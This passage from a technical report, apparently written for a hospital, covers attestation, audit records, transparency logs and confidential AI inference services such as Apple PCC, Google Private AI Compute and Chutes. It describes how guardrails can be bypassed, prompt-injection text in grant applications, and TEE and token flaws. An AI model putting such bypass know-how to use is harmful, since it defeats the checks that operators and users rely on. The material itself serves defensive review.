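5. Until 00:59, the host can still show its last result to a key broker and receive keys.

The revoked host can receive keys for almost 25 hours. The limit is:

time between list downloads + lifetime of a result = 24 hours + 1 hour = 25 hours

Cutting a result's lifetime to five minutes would shorten the limit by only 55 minutes, while downloading the list every hour would reduce it to two hours. If the broker has the verifier run a new check for every request, as Trustee does, the result's lifetime no longer affects the limit.

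Caching verification data lengthens the delay. Intel suggests that operators can run a cache either on each host or centrally. If the cache and the verifier each refresh once a day, the limit rises to 24 + 24 + 1 = 49 hours. An operator that runs the cache cannot alter a signed list, but it could deliberately supply an old one that has not yet expired. If the expiry date were 30 days away, a revoked host could receive keys for a month. The hospital's verifier should therefore download the lists directly from the chip maker.

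The operator keeps a separate revocation list for its site endorsements, for example to exclude a server it has sold. A verifier that refreshes the chip maker's list every hour but the site's list once a day could still accept that server for 25 hours. These limits all start when someone revokes the certificate, and a stolen key may go unnoticed for much longer before that.

### Recovering after a firmware update

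When a vulnerability requires new firmware, Intel defines a new security level for the affected platforms and starts a process called trusted computing base (TCB) recovery. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* explains that the parties involved must deploy the updates before attestation can confirm them. As with the demoted AMD hosts, the hospital's broker refuses each unpatched host until it attests again with a certificate for the new level. Successful attestation after the update does not show whether anyone exploited the flaw beforehand.

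The verifier's settings affect how soon it rates unpatched hosts as out of date. Intel offers "early" and "standard" verification data, and a post by Intel on its support forum describes a 12-month delay between them. A verifier that uses the standard data could rate a vulnerable server as up to date for most of a year. The delay gives operators time to install updates, and Intel now lets verifiers choose a level between the two. The hospital should use the early data and decide for itself whether to allow any exceptions.

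Once a product reaches its end-of-servicing date, updates stop, Intel no longer looks for vulnerabilities in it, and a verifier using the newest data will never give it a positive result. The hospital should ask for this date before it signs a long contract.

### What to record about a job

Regulators and institutional review boards need audit trails they can inspect months or years later, according to *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025). EU law may also require records. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), which tests how reliably a system saves its policy decisions, cites Article 12 of the EU AI Act on automatic record keeping.

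The hospital needs to store the raw evidence and the verification data used at the time along with the verifier's result, because the result can be wrong. Scott_R_Intel reported in *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update* that an oversight had made Intel's service demand a stricter update than some machines needed. Intel separately warned that its verification library could omit security advisories from its list, although the overall status was still correct. The hospital can use the raw evidence to repeat a check with corrected software, and the stored verification data to explain why the verifier accepted or refused a host.

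A record for the training job should contain:

| Item | Later use |
|---|---|
| Raw reports from every processor and GPU, with their nonces | Repeating the check |
| Certificates, revocation lists and firmware data as they stood | Judging the decision by what the verifier knew |
| Verifier's result, with the version and hash of the policy | Finding decisions that a faulty policy affected |
| Hashes of the model, code, training data and output | Identifying what the job used and produced |
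| Chip identifiers and site endorsements of all the hosts | Finding jobs that ran on a compromised chip |
| Start and end times, and when hosts joined or left | Working out which hosts held keys, and when |
| Signature and independent timestamp | Showing who made the record, and that it existed by that date |

An independent timestamp protects against later theft of the signing key. Someone who stole the key next year could sign a false record and backdate it to this year, but could not get an independent timestamp for this year.

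The key broker should write the first part of the record before it releases a key, and the workload should add the end time and the hash of the trained model. If the job crashes, the record will still show which hosts received keys.

A service that answers individual requests may need smaller records. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes a record for every answer, containing hashes of the query, the response and the model's weights, plus the device's identifier and the software version. Each record includes the previous record's hash, so changing an old record breaks the chain. But to check an old record against the latest one, an auditor needs every record in between.

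### How a transparency log reveals changes

A transparency log is an append-only list of records that lets readers detect later changes. It usually arranges hashes of the records in a Merkle tree, which allows an auditor to check one record without the others. With eight records, the log first hashes each record to get h1 to h8, and then combines the hashes in pairs:

```
h12 = H(h1 || h2)       h34 = H(h3 || h4)
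h56 = H(h5 || h6)       h78 = H(h7 || h8)

h1234 = H(h12 || h34)   h5678 = H(h56 || h78)

root  = H(h1234 || h5678)
```

The log's operator signs the root, and the hospital keeps a copy. Suppose the hospital's job is record 3. To prove that this record is in the log, the operator supplies h4, h12 and h5678. An auditor then does the following:

1. Hash record 3 to get h3.
2. Combine h3 with h4 to get h34.
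3. Combine h12 with h34 to get h1234.
4. Combine h1234 with h5678, and compare the result with the signed root.

If someone has changed a host's identifier in record 3, the auditor computes a different h3 and therefore a different root. The operator could rebuild the tree with the altered record, but the new root would not match the hospital's copy.

These inclusion proofs stay small because doubling the number of records adds only one hash to each proof. A proof needs three hashes for eight records and 27 for 80 million. *Right to History* (2026) cites an earlier log design that needed only 3 KB of proof for 80 million events.

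The operator can also prove that it has only added records to the log. If the log grows from 8 records to 16, the new root is the hash of the old root joined to the root for records 9 to 16. The operator supplies the root for the added records, and the hospital combines it with the old root it saved and checks that the resulting hash matches the new root.

A dishonest operator could still show one log to the hospital and a different one to a regulator, which is called a split view. It could also present an old copy of the log that leaves out recent records. Readers, or independent witnesses acting for them, can detect a split view by comparing signed roots.

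In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) instead run the log inside a TEE. Their system, CORDE, records any user data that an AI agent is about to send outside its own TEE, and sends the data only after the log confirms the entry. Attestation alone would not prevent a split view, because two logs could run the same approved software. CORDE therefore ties the agent's service to one log's public key, which the user checks before sending data. When the user later requests their entries, the log signs a nonce and the number of the latest entry, so the user can tell whether any are missing.

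Over 723 tasks, recording every disclosure made the average task 0.44% slower. The agents spent nearly all their time on inference, so a faster model would make the same delay more noticeable.

The log also depends on its TEE. Shiina and colleagues ran it on SEV-SNP, so a flaw like Mior could expose both the workload and the log. If too many of the log's machines fail at once, the log permanently loses its signing key and latest state. The hospital should keep its own copies of its records and the signed roots, preferably on ordinary servers it controls.

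### Linking records to claims about AI systems

The same kind of record can support a claim about what an AI system did. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, address developers who advertise a guardrail, software that checks an AI system's inputs or outputs, but do not run it. Their method works like this:

1. The developer puts an open-source guardrail in a TEE, which measures it.
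2. The developer loads a private agent, which has to send its inputs and outputs through the guardrail.
3. For each response, the TEE signs the guardrail's measurement with a hash of the user's input and the response.
4. The user compares the measurement with the published code, and the hash with the messages they sent and received.

The user learns that the guardrail's code ran, without seeing the agent. In tests on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, the method detected every altered guardrail, response and attestation. But the guardrail code called an AI model on an outside service to judge the content, so the attestation covered the call but not the model that answered it. That model missed 46% of the unsafe examples. A malicious developer can study the open-source guardrail to find ways around it, and a badly designed program might let the agent run commands inside the TEE and bypass the guardrail.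 Jin and colleagues warn against advertising the method as proof of safety.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a record for a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. The agency keeps its model and scoring rules secret so that applicants cannot tailor their applications to them, but publishes their hashes in a transparency log when it adopts them. For each application, a TEE signs hashes of the original file, the cleaned text, the full input to the model and the output. An appeal board can then check that the agency used the approved model and rules and has not changed the score.

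Software outside the TEE cleans the text, partly to remove hidden instructions to the model. An auditor has to repeat this step to confirm that nobody removed anything else. Bicakci also notes that the agency would have a conflict of interest if it maintained its own list of approved hashes, and recommends that an independent body maintain the list.

Attested property cards extend the idea to how a model was made. *Laminator* (2024) introduced them using Intel's SGX, and Chantasantitam and colleagues adapted them to large language models on TDX and an H100. A card for fine-tuning, for example, links the hashes of the original model, the data and the settings to the hash of the resulting model. Another card can link that model to one of its answers, so an auditor can follow the chain from the training data to the answer.

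Training makes the data hard to hash, because the software reads records from an untrusted disk in random order and an ordinary running hash would change with the order. Chantasantitam and colleagues hash each record together with its position, treat the results as numbers and multiply them modulo a large prime:

h(record 1, 1) × h(record 2, 2) × h(record 3, 3) × …

Multiplication gives the same answer in any order, but if the operator swaps two records on the disk, their positions no longer match and the final value changes.

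Their paper reports overhead below 11% for common operations, but its percentages are shares of the total time including the measurements. Compared with the same work without measurements, the increases are larger:

| Operation | Added time, data in memory | Added time, data on disk |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing a dataset | 0.4% | 60% |
| Training a small model | 0.01% | 6% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.1–0.2% | 1.4–2.1% |
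| Testing on multiple-choice questions | 0.9–2.6% | 8–13% |

Hashing a record from disk takes about 2.4 milliseconds whatever the operation, so it slows short operations proportionally more. For inference, most of the added time comes from hashing the model. Proving a single answer made the run two to three times as long, while proving a session of 50 prompts added 4 to 13%. The 15-gigabyte model took about 27 seconds to hash. At that speed, a 72-gigabyte model would take a little over two minutes, so the hospital should hash its model once at loading rather than for every answer.

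*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses a TEE to prove a test result. The model company and the auditor each send encrypted material to the TEE, which runs the test and signs the score with hashes of the model, the test code and the data. Users can later check that they are talking to the model that got that score. In the prototype, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in a Nitro Enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary processor and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper gives the ratio as 21.7, but that figure compares the ordinary processor with the GPU. A confidential GPU should cost far less than the enclave, but Schnabl and colleagues did not test one.

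| System | What a valid record proves | Measured overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Guardrail | The published guardrail code ran for this response | 25–38% more time, plus about 0.1 seconds per attestation; server cost 18.5 times as much |
| Grant evaluation | The approved model and rules produced this score from this text | Not measured |
| Property cards | This model came from these data and settings, or gave this answer | From almost nothing to three times the running time |
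| Attestable Audits | This model got this score on this test | 2.2 times the cost of the same processor without a TEE |

### False reports and missing machines

A log would also preserve a forged report, such as one made with Mior, and the report's inclusion proof would be correct. Once researchers published the flaw, the hospital could search the raw evidence for jobs that ran on the affected processors and firmware, but it still could not tell whether anyone had attacked those jobs.

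If someone discovers next year that one version of the model company's software leaked scans, a record of each program's hash will help the hospital find every job that used that version. Recording the hash does not show that the program is safe.

A log misses any machine that never writes to it. Logging every key release covers machines that get their keys from the broker, but not machines that use weights an attacker has already copied.

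Missing records are a central problem for a proposal to use attestation in international agreements on AI. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider how countries could check each other's large AI projects, which use thousands of chips for months. One method is the hardware-backed workload certificate, in which AI chips sign a statement of which code and data produced a model, or which model produced an output. A country that broke the agreement could delete the certificate for a forbidden training run.

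Baker and colleagues suggest that chips could securely count the certificates they produce, or that inspectors could compare the certificates with the total computing time available. For example, 1,000 GPUs running for 30 days provide 720,000 GPU-hours. If the certificates account for only 600,000, the country has to explain the other 120,000. The comparison works only if inspectors know how many chips the country has and how much of the time they were running.

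A country could also disguise a forbidden model as harmless data, so the software that issues certificates would have to work out what the chips were actually doing. A more basic obstacle is chip security, since a country may not trust the company that designed or made the chips. Replacing four million GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues expect that, without a major effort, chip-based checks will probably have flaws that let countries get around them. They therefore treat certificates as one of six possible layers of verification, alongside network monitoring, power sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence work. The proposal is still at the research stage.

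### Keeping the record from exposing customers

A detailed record can reveal sensitive information. If the hospital published chip identifiers and times, a competitor of the model company could see how many servers each job used and when. Anyone who knew where a chip was could work out which site held patient data, and two customers whose records listed the same chip would learn that they had shared a server. *RATS Privacy Framework* (2026), a draft on privacy in attestation, also considers verifiers and relying parties that demand evidence to extract sensitive data from a machine.

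The hospital should keep the full record private and put only its hash in a public log. Some of the record's contents may be easy to guess, such as a chip identifier from a known list or a finding that can only be "urgent" or "routine". If the log contained a plain hash of one of these, anyone could hash each possibility and look for a match. The hospital can prevent this by adding a long random number to the record before hashing it. It can later give an auditor the record, the random number and the inclusion proof without revealing other customers' records.

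## Examining AI services that say they run confidentially

When a doctor at the hospital asks a Mac or iPhone to summarise an email about a patient, the device may send the email to a data centre. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) found that Apple's devices use the company's servers for email summaries without telling the user, and have no setting that limits them to the on-device model. Apple promises that nobody else can read the email and that its servers delete it after answering. Google and Meta make similar promises, and smaller companies sell confidential inference to anyone. The hospital didn't build these services, so it has to judge them from outside.

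### Five questions to ask

1. **Can an outsider obtain the evidence?** Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, note that organisations quite often claim to run one program when people suspect them of running another. If only the operator sees the attestation reports, users have to take its word.
2. **Can an outsider reproduce the software's measurement?** A published hash is of little use unless someone independent can match it to a program they can study.
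3. **Does the connection end inside the attested machine?** Otherwise, a gateway could read the email on the way.
4. **Which parts lie outside the protection?** Forough and colleagues point out that stored memory, outside tools and messages between AI agents can all cross the boundary, even when the model itself runs in a TEE. Apple's description of its service in an audit report by EY (2026) excludes any request that Apple Intelligence passes to ChatGPT.
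5. **Who holds the machines?** Someone who can open a server has attacks that no firmware update fixes.

It also matters who checked the service's claims. A user's device can check every request, but an auditor checks once, within an agreed scope, and the operator may change the software the next day. If neither has checked a claim, users have only the operator's word for it.

### Routing a request without revealing the user

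An attacker who has broken into one server would like to steer a particular person's requests to it. Apple and Google try to prevent this by hiding the sender's identity from whoever chooses the server.

These services send requests through a relay that another company runs. The relay receives the user's IP address but passes only its own address to the AI service. The service can decrypt the request, but the relay cannot. Google uses Cloudflare and Fastly as relays.

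The operator still needs to confirm that a request comes from a genuine customer. It does this with a blind signature, which lets it sign a token without seeing it. The operator has a public key (N, e) and a private number d. The device picks a token m and a random number r, and both sides keep only the remainder after dividing by N:

1. The device proves that it is eligible and sends m × r^e.
2. The operator raises this to the power d and returns the result, which equals m^d × r.
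3. The device divides by r to get m^d, an ordinary signature on m.
4. Later, the device presents m and m^d through the relay. The operator checks that (m^d)^e = m.

In a small example, N = 33, e = 3, d = 7, the token is 5 and r = 2. The device computes 5 × 2³ = 40 and sends the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 7. The operator computes 7⁷ and returns its remainder, 28, which the device divides by r to get the signature, 14. The signature is valid because 14³ leaves a remainder of 5, the token. The operator saw 7 and 28 when it signed, and 5 and 14 when the device used the token. It cannot match the two pairs, because any other user's signing request would also fit this token for some value of r. Real keys have hundreds of digits, and the real scheme also hashes and pads the token.

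Apple signs a long-lived token this way, which the device exchanges through the relay for a batch of one-time tokens. A request then goes as follows:

1. A load balancer that doesn't know who is asking offers the device a small set of servers.
2. The device checks the evidence from those servers and encrypts the request so that only they can read it.
3. It sends the request through the relay with a one-time token.

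Suppose there are 1,000 servers and each request is readable by 10 of them. One compromised server could then decrypt at most about 1% of requests, and the attacker could not choose whose.

*Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), an audit of Google's system by the security company NCC Group, describes the limits of routing. Google and a relay company could identify users by working together, most plausibly under a court order. Timing can also link a user to a prompt, because if only one person is using the service, the request for a token and the prompt that follows must come from the same person. Google replies that its many simultaneous users hide these patterns. Routing also cannot hide a patient's identity if the prompt includes the patient's name.

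Dittmar and colleagues tested Apple's tokens by altering the copies stored on their own devices. A one-time token worked between two and five times. Apple's servers also accepted one-time tokens that came from a different device's long-lived token, and did not check the long-lived token's signature. These faults mainly weaken Apple's defences against overuse. The greater privacy risk comes from the design, which puts a value in each one-time token that links it to the long-lived token. A compromised server could use this value to tell which of the requests it received belong together. Apple acknowledged the reports and clarified its documentation, but did not change the protocol or the checks.

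### Apple Private Cloud Compute

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a device that does much of the checking. Before sending a request, the device confirms that each server has a certificate from Apple and that the server's measurement appears in a public transparency log. It then encrypts the request to a key that the server's security processor holds, so load balancers cannot read it.

Apple also makes the chips and issues the certificates. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) warned that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. The log makes it hard for Apple to change the software secretly, but users still have to trust that Apple's chips accurately report which software they are running.

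Apple publishes every production software image and tools for running it on a Mac. Researchers can compare an image with its measurement in the log. But Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish an image after logging it, so a phone may send data to software that outsiders cannot yet inspect. Apple has released only part of the source code, and nobody outside the company can rebuild the images from it. Researchers must study the compiled programs instead, which is slower. Dittmar and colleagues studied the user-side software this way and confirmed that, apart from the token faults, it uses the protocol Apple describes.

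The published images have already helped a researcher at Sentry Security find a serious flaw. Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* describes how the researcher planted files on a server as it started and redirected its activity logs to an outside address. The logs showed which app had made a request, how long the prompt was and how quickly the model answered. Attestation didn't reveal the change because the measurement covered the approved software but not the writable files that affected its behaviour.

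Apple paid the researcher $150,000 and fixed the flaw in release 5E290.3. The official record, Apple's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), appeared on 18 May. The researcher tested only Apple's research environment, so the finding is not evidence that anyone attacked a live server. An examiner should still ask every operator which writable files and settings its measurements do not cover.

Apple guards against physical tampering by photographing a server's components in high resolution before sealing it, then inspecting the server again in the data centre. An outside observer monitors the process. EY examined how Apple prepares and certifies its servers, and concluded on 25 June 2026 that the controls had been effective from May 2025 to April 2026. EY did not examine the work of Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, which provide physical security for some of the sites. EY wrote its report for Apple,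 members of Apple's research device programme and enterprise customers, so the hospital should check whether it is entitled to rely on the report.

### Apple's service on Google's servers

MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reported on 8 June that Apple would process some requests on Google Cloud as well as on its own servers. The Google servers use Intel TDX, NVIDIA GPUs with confidential computing, and Google's Titan security chip.

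Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a design that supplements TDX with other protections against the host. Apple treats the host's firmware and operating system as part of the trusted computing base and promises to publish all the binaries. It also keeps an append-only ledger of every Google Cloud machine in the service. For components that could leak user data, the evidence depends on at least two roots of trust from independent companies. Stealing an Intel attestation key, as the TEE.fail researchers did, should therefore not be enough to pass off a false server.

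*The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) observes that this arrangement also requires users to trust more companies, firmware and supply chains. The second root of trust makes evidence harder to forge, but it protects less against a flaw in a component that handles readable data. If the GPU leaked prompts, both roots could still correctly confirm that it was running the approved firmware.

Much of this was not yet in place at launch. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview. It also promised researchers access to live servers, and an updated security guide later in the year. InfoQ (2026) reported that Apple and Google had not disclosed which regions or how much capacity the service would use. EY's audit covered servers with Apple's own chips, so it does not verify the protections on the Google servers. Before relying on the Google servers, the hospital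 should ask Apple which protections are now active.

### Google Private AI Compute

Google's service runs Gemini models for features on its users' devices. Requests first reach servers protected by AMD SEV-SNP and then go to Google's own TPUs. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes the TPU platform's security as comparable to that of a typical TEE. Google designs and builds that hardware, so no independent chip maker backs the claim.

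The user's device checks less than Apple's does. It has a Google public key built in, and Google's key store holds the matching private key. When a server asks the store to decrypt data from the device, the process is:

1. The server sends its attestation evidence to Borg Prime, the system that manages tasks across Google's network.
2. Borg Prime checks the evidence and issues a token.
3. The key store checks the token and decrypts the data for the server.

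The device therefore knows that Google has approved the server, but it relies on Google to have judged the evidence correctly.

Google publishes hashes of the service's application software before that software handles requests, but Anderson and colleagues found that only Google and auditors it gives internal access could verify whether someone had compromised the system. The researchers also could not tell whether the log covered all the settings that affect security.

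The audit took 100 person-days, and NCC Group published the results in November 2025. It produced eleven findings: three medium risk, four low risk and four informational. Two of the medium-risk flaws could let an attacker exhaust a server's memory, and the third was the timing problem. Google was working on fixes for the memory flaws and for a low-risk weakness in how the protocol records its own messages. Google said it had already fixed a verification tool that repeated false input as though it were genuine. The report lists all eleven findings as "Reported", so it does not confirm that any fix worked.

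The scope excluded the SEV-SNP platform. This matters more now because researchers have since published attacks, including Fabricked and Mior, that a Google administrator with enough access might be able to use. Users depend on Google's internal controls and on how quickly it installs AMD's fixes.

Anderson and colleagues concluded that only Google as a whole, and no single insider, should be able to expose user data. They consider Google's power over its own hardware unavoidable. That seems right, but Google could still let outsiders inspect the software, as Apple does. In 2025 Google planned to let experts examine the attestation evidence and confirm that it includes only approved programs. The hospital should ask to see the results of that work before treating the service as independently verifiable. Until then, Pixel owners can at least check the network log in their settings to see when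 the phone has used the service.

### Meta, Azure and Anthropic

One favourable audit is not enough. Trail of Bits audited Meta's Private Processing but missed the relay flaw that SC Magazine UK reported. NCC Group's *Reports* lists a separate 2025 review of WhatsApp's message summaries. The hospital should ask Meta for a formal analysis of the current protocol, which would address the third question.

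An examination of confidential inference on Azure should mainly establish who checks the attestation evidence. Microsoft (2026) disclosed a spoofing vulnerability in its Azure Attestation service on 9 June and rated it important. The notice isn't specific to AI inference, but any customer whose key broker trusts that service should confirm that Microsoft has fixed the flaw. A customer that can send the raw evidence to a second verifier depends less on Microsoft's verifier.

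Anthropic has published a paper on the design of confidential inference. Customers can learn from a design where a prompt would be readable, but they need a running service to get evidence they can check. Anthropic runs its models on several kinds of accelerator, so a customer should ask which of them a confidential service would use and whether requests could be sent to the others during busy periods.

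### Networks of independent machine owners

Chutes runs AI models on servers owned by many independent people or companies, whom it calls miners. It gives outsiders more evidence than Google does. Agar reports that anyone can download current TDX quotes and GPU reports for Chutes servers, along with the measurements Chutes accepts for each type of hardware. The source code is public too. But outsiders cannot yet rebuild the software and get the same measurement, and Chutes is still developing a tool that would let ordinary users check the evidence.

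For now, Chutes does the routine checking. A server must pass attestation when it starts, when it joins the network and whenever it receives a new workload. The server's main disk is encrypted, and Chutes releases the passphrase only after the server passes the first check. Servers accept only programs that Chutes has built and signed. Server owners cannot open a command prompt inside a workload or read the logs of a private one. They can read some logs from a public workload while it starts up, but not once it begins serving users.

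These measures restrict what owners can do through software. But the physical risk is greater than at Apple or Google because an owner can open the server at home. Chutes' servers use TDX, so an owner who stole an Intel key could send Chutes false evidence, collect the disk passphrase and join the network with a computer that has no TEE. TEE.fail showed that applications built on Phala's dstack face the same risk.

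Chutes separates its servers, which limits how far an attacker can spread but doesn't protect users whose requests reach a compromised server. The network could refuse a chip identifier that appears on more than one server, which would at least force an attacker to extract a key for each false server. It would need independent site endorsements to deal with the physical risk itself, and Agar does not describe any.

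The hospital could reasonably use such a network for public data, but not for scans, because strangers can open the servers in private. Publishing the evidence lets more people check it but doesn't remove that risk.

The table gives the answers for Apple, Google and Chutes. "Not stated" means that the operator's published account does not answer the question.

| Question | Apple, own servers | Apple on Google Cloud | Google Private AI Compute | Chutes |
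|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can an outsider obtain the evidence? | Yes, the user's device checks it | Device accepts only software Apple has approved; research access promised | Only auditors whom Google admits; wider inspection planned | Yes, from a public address |
| Can an outsider reproduce the measurement? | Can compare published images with the log, but not rebuild them from source | Publication of all binaries promised | No, only hashes are public | Source is public, but reproducible builds are not ready |
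| Does the connection end in the attested machine? | Yes, the device encrypts to the server's key | Same requirement; technical details promised | Yes, but Google judges the evidence | Not stated how a user can confirm it |
| What lies outside the protection? | Requests passed to ChatGPT; some writable files before the 2026 fix | Full list not stated | Some settings may be outside the log | Physical attacks on GPU links |
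| Who holds the machines? | Apple, partly in other companies' data centres | Google; regions not stated | Google | Independent owners; site endorsement not stated |
| How does it hide the user? | Outside relay and blind signatures | Same requirement; details not stated | Outside relays and blind signatures | Not stated |
| What have outside auditors examined? | Server preparation (EY, June 2026) | Not stated | Design and selected software, but not SEV-SNP (NCC Group, November 2025) | Not stated |
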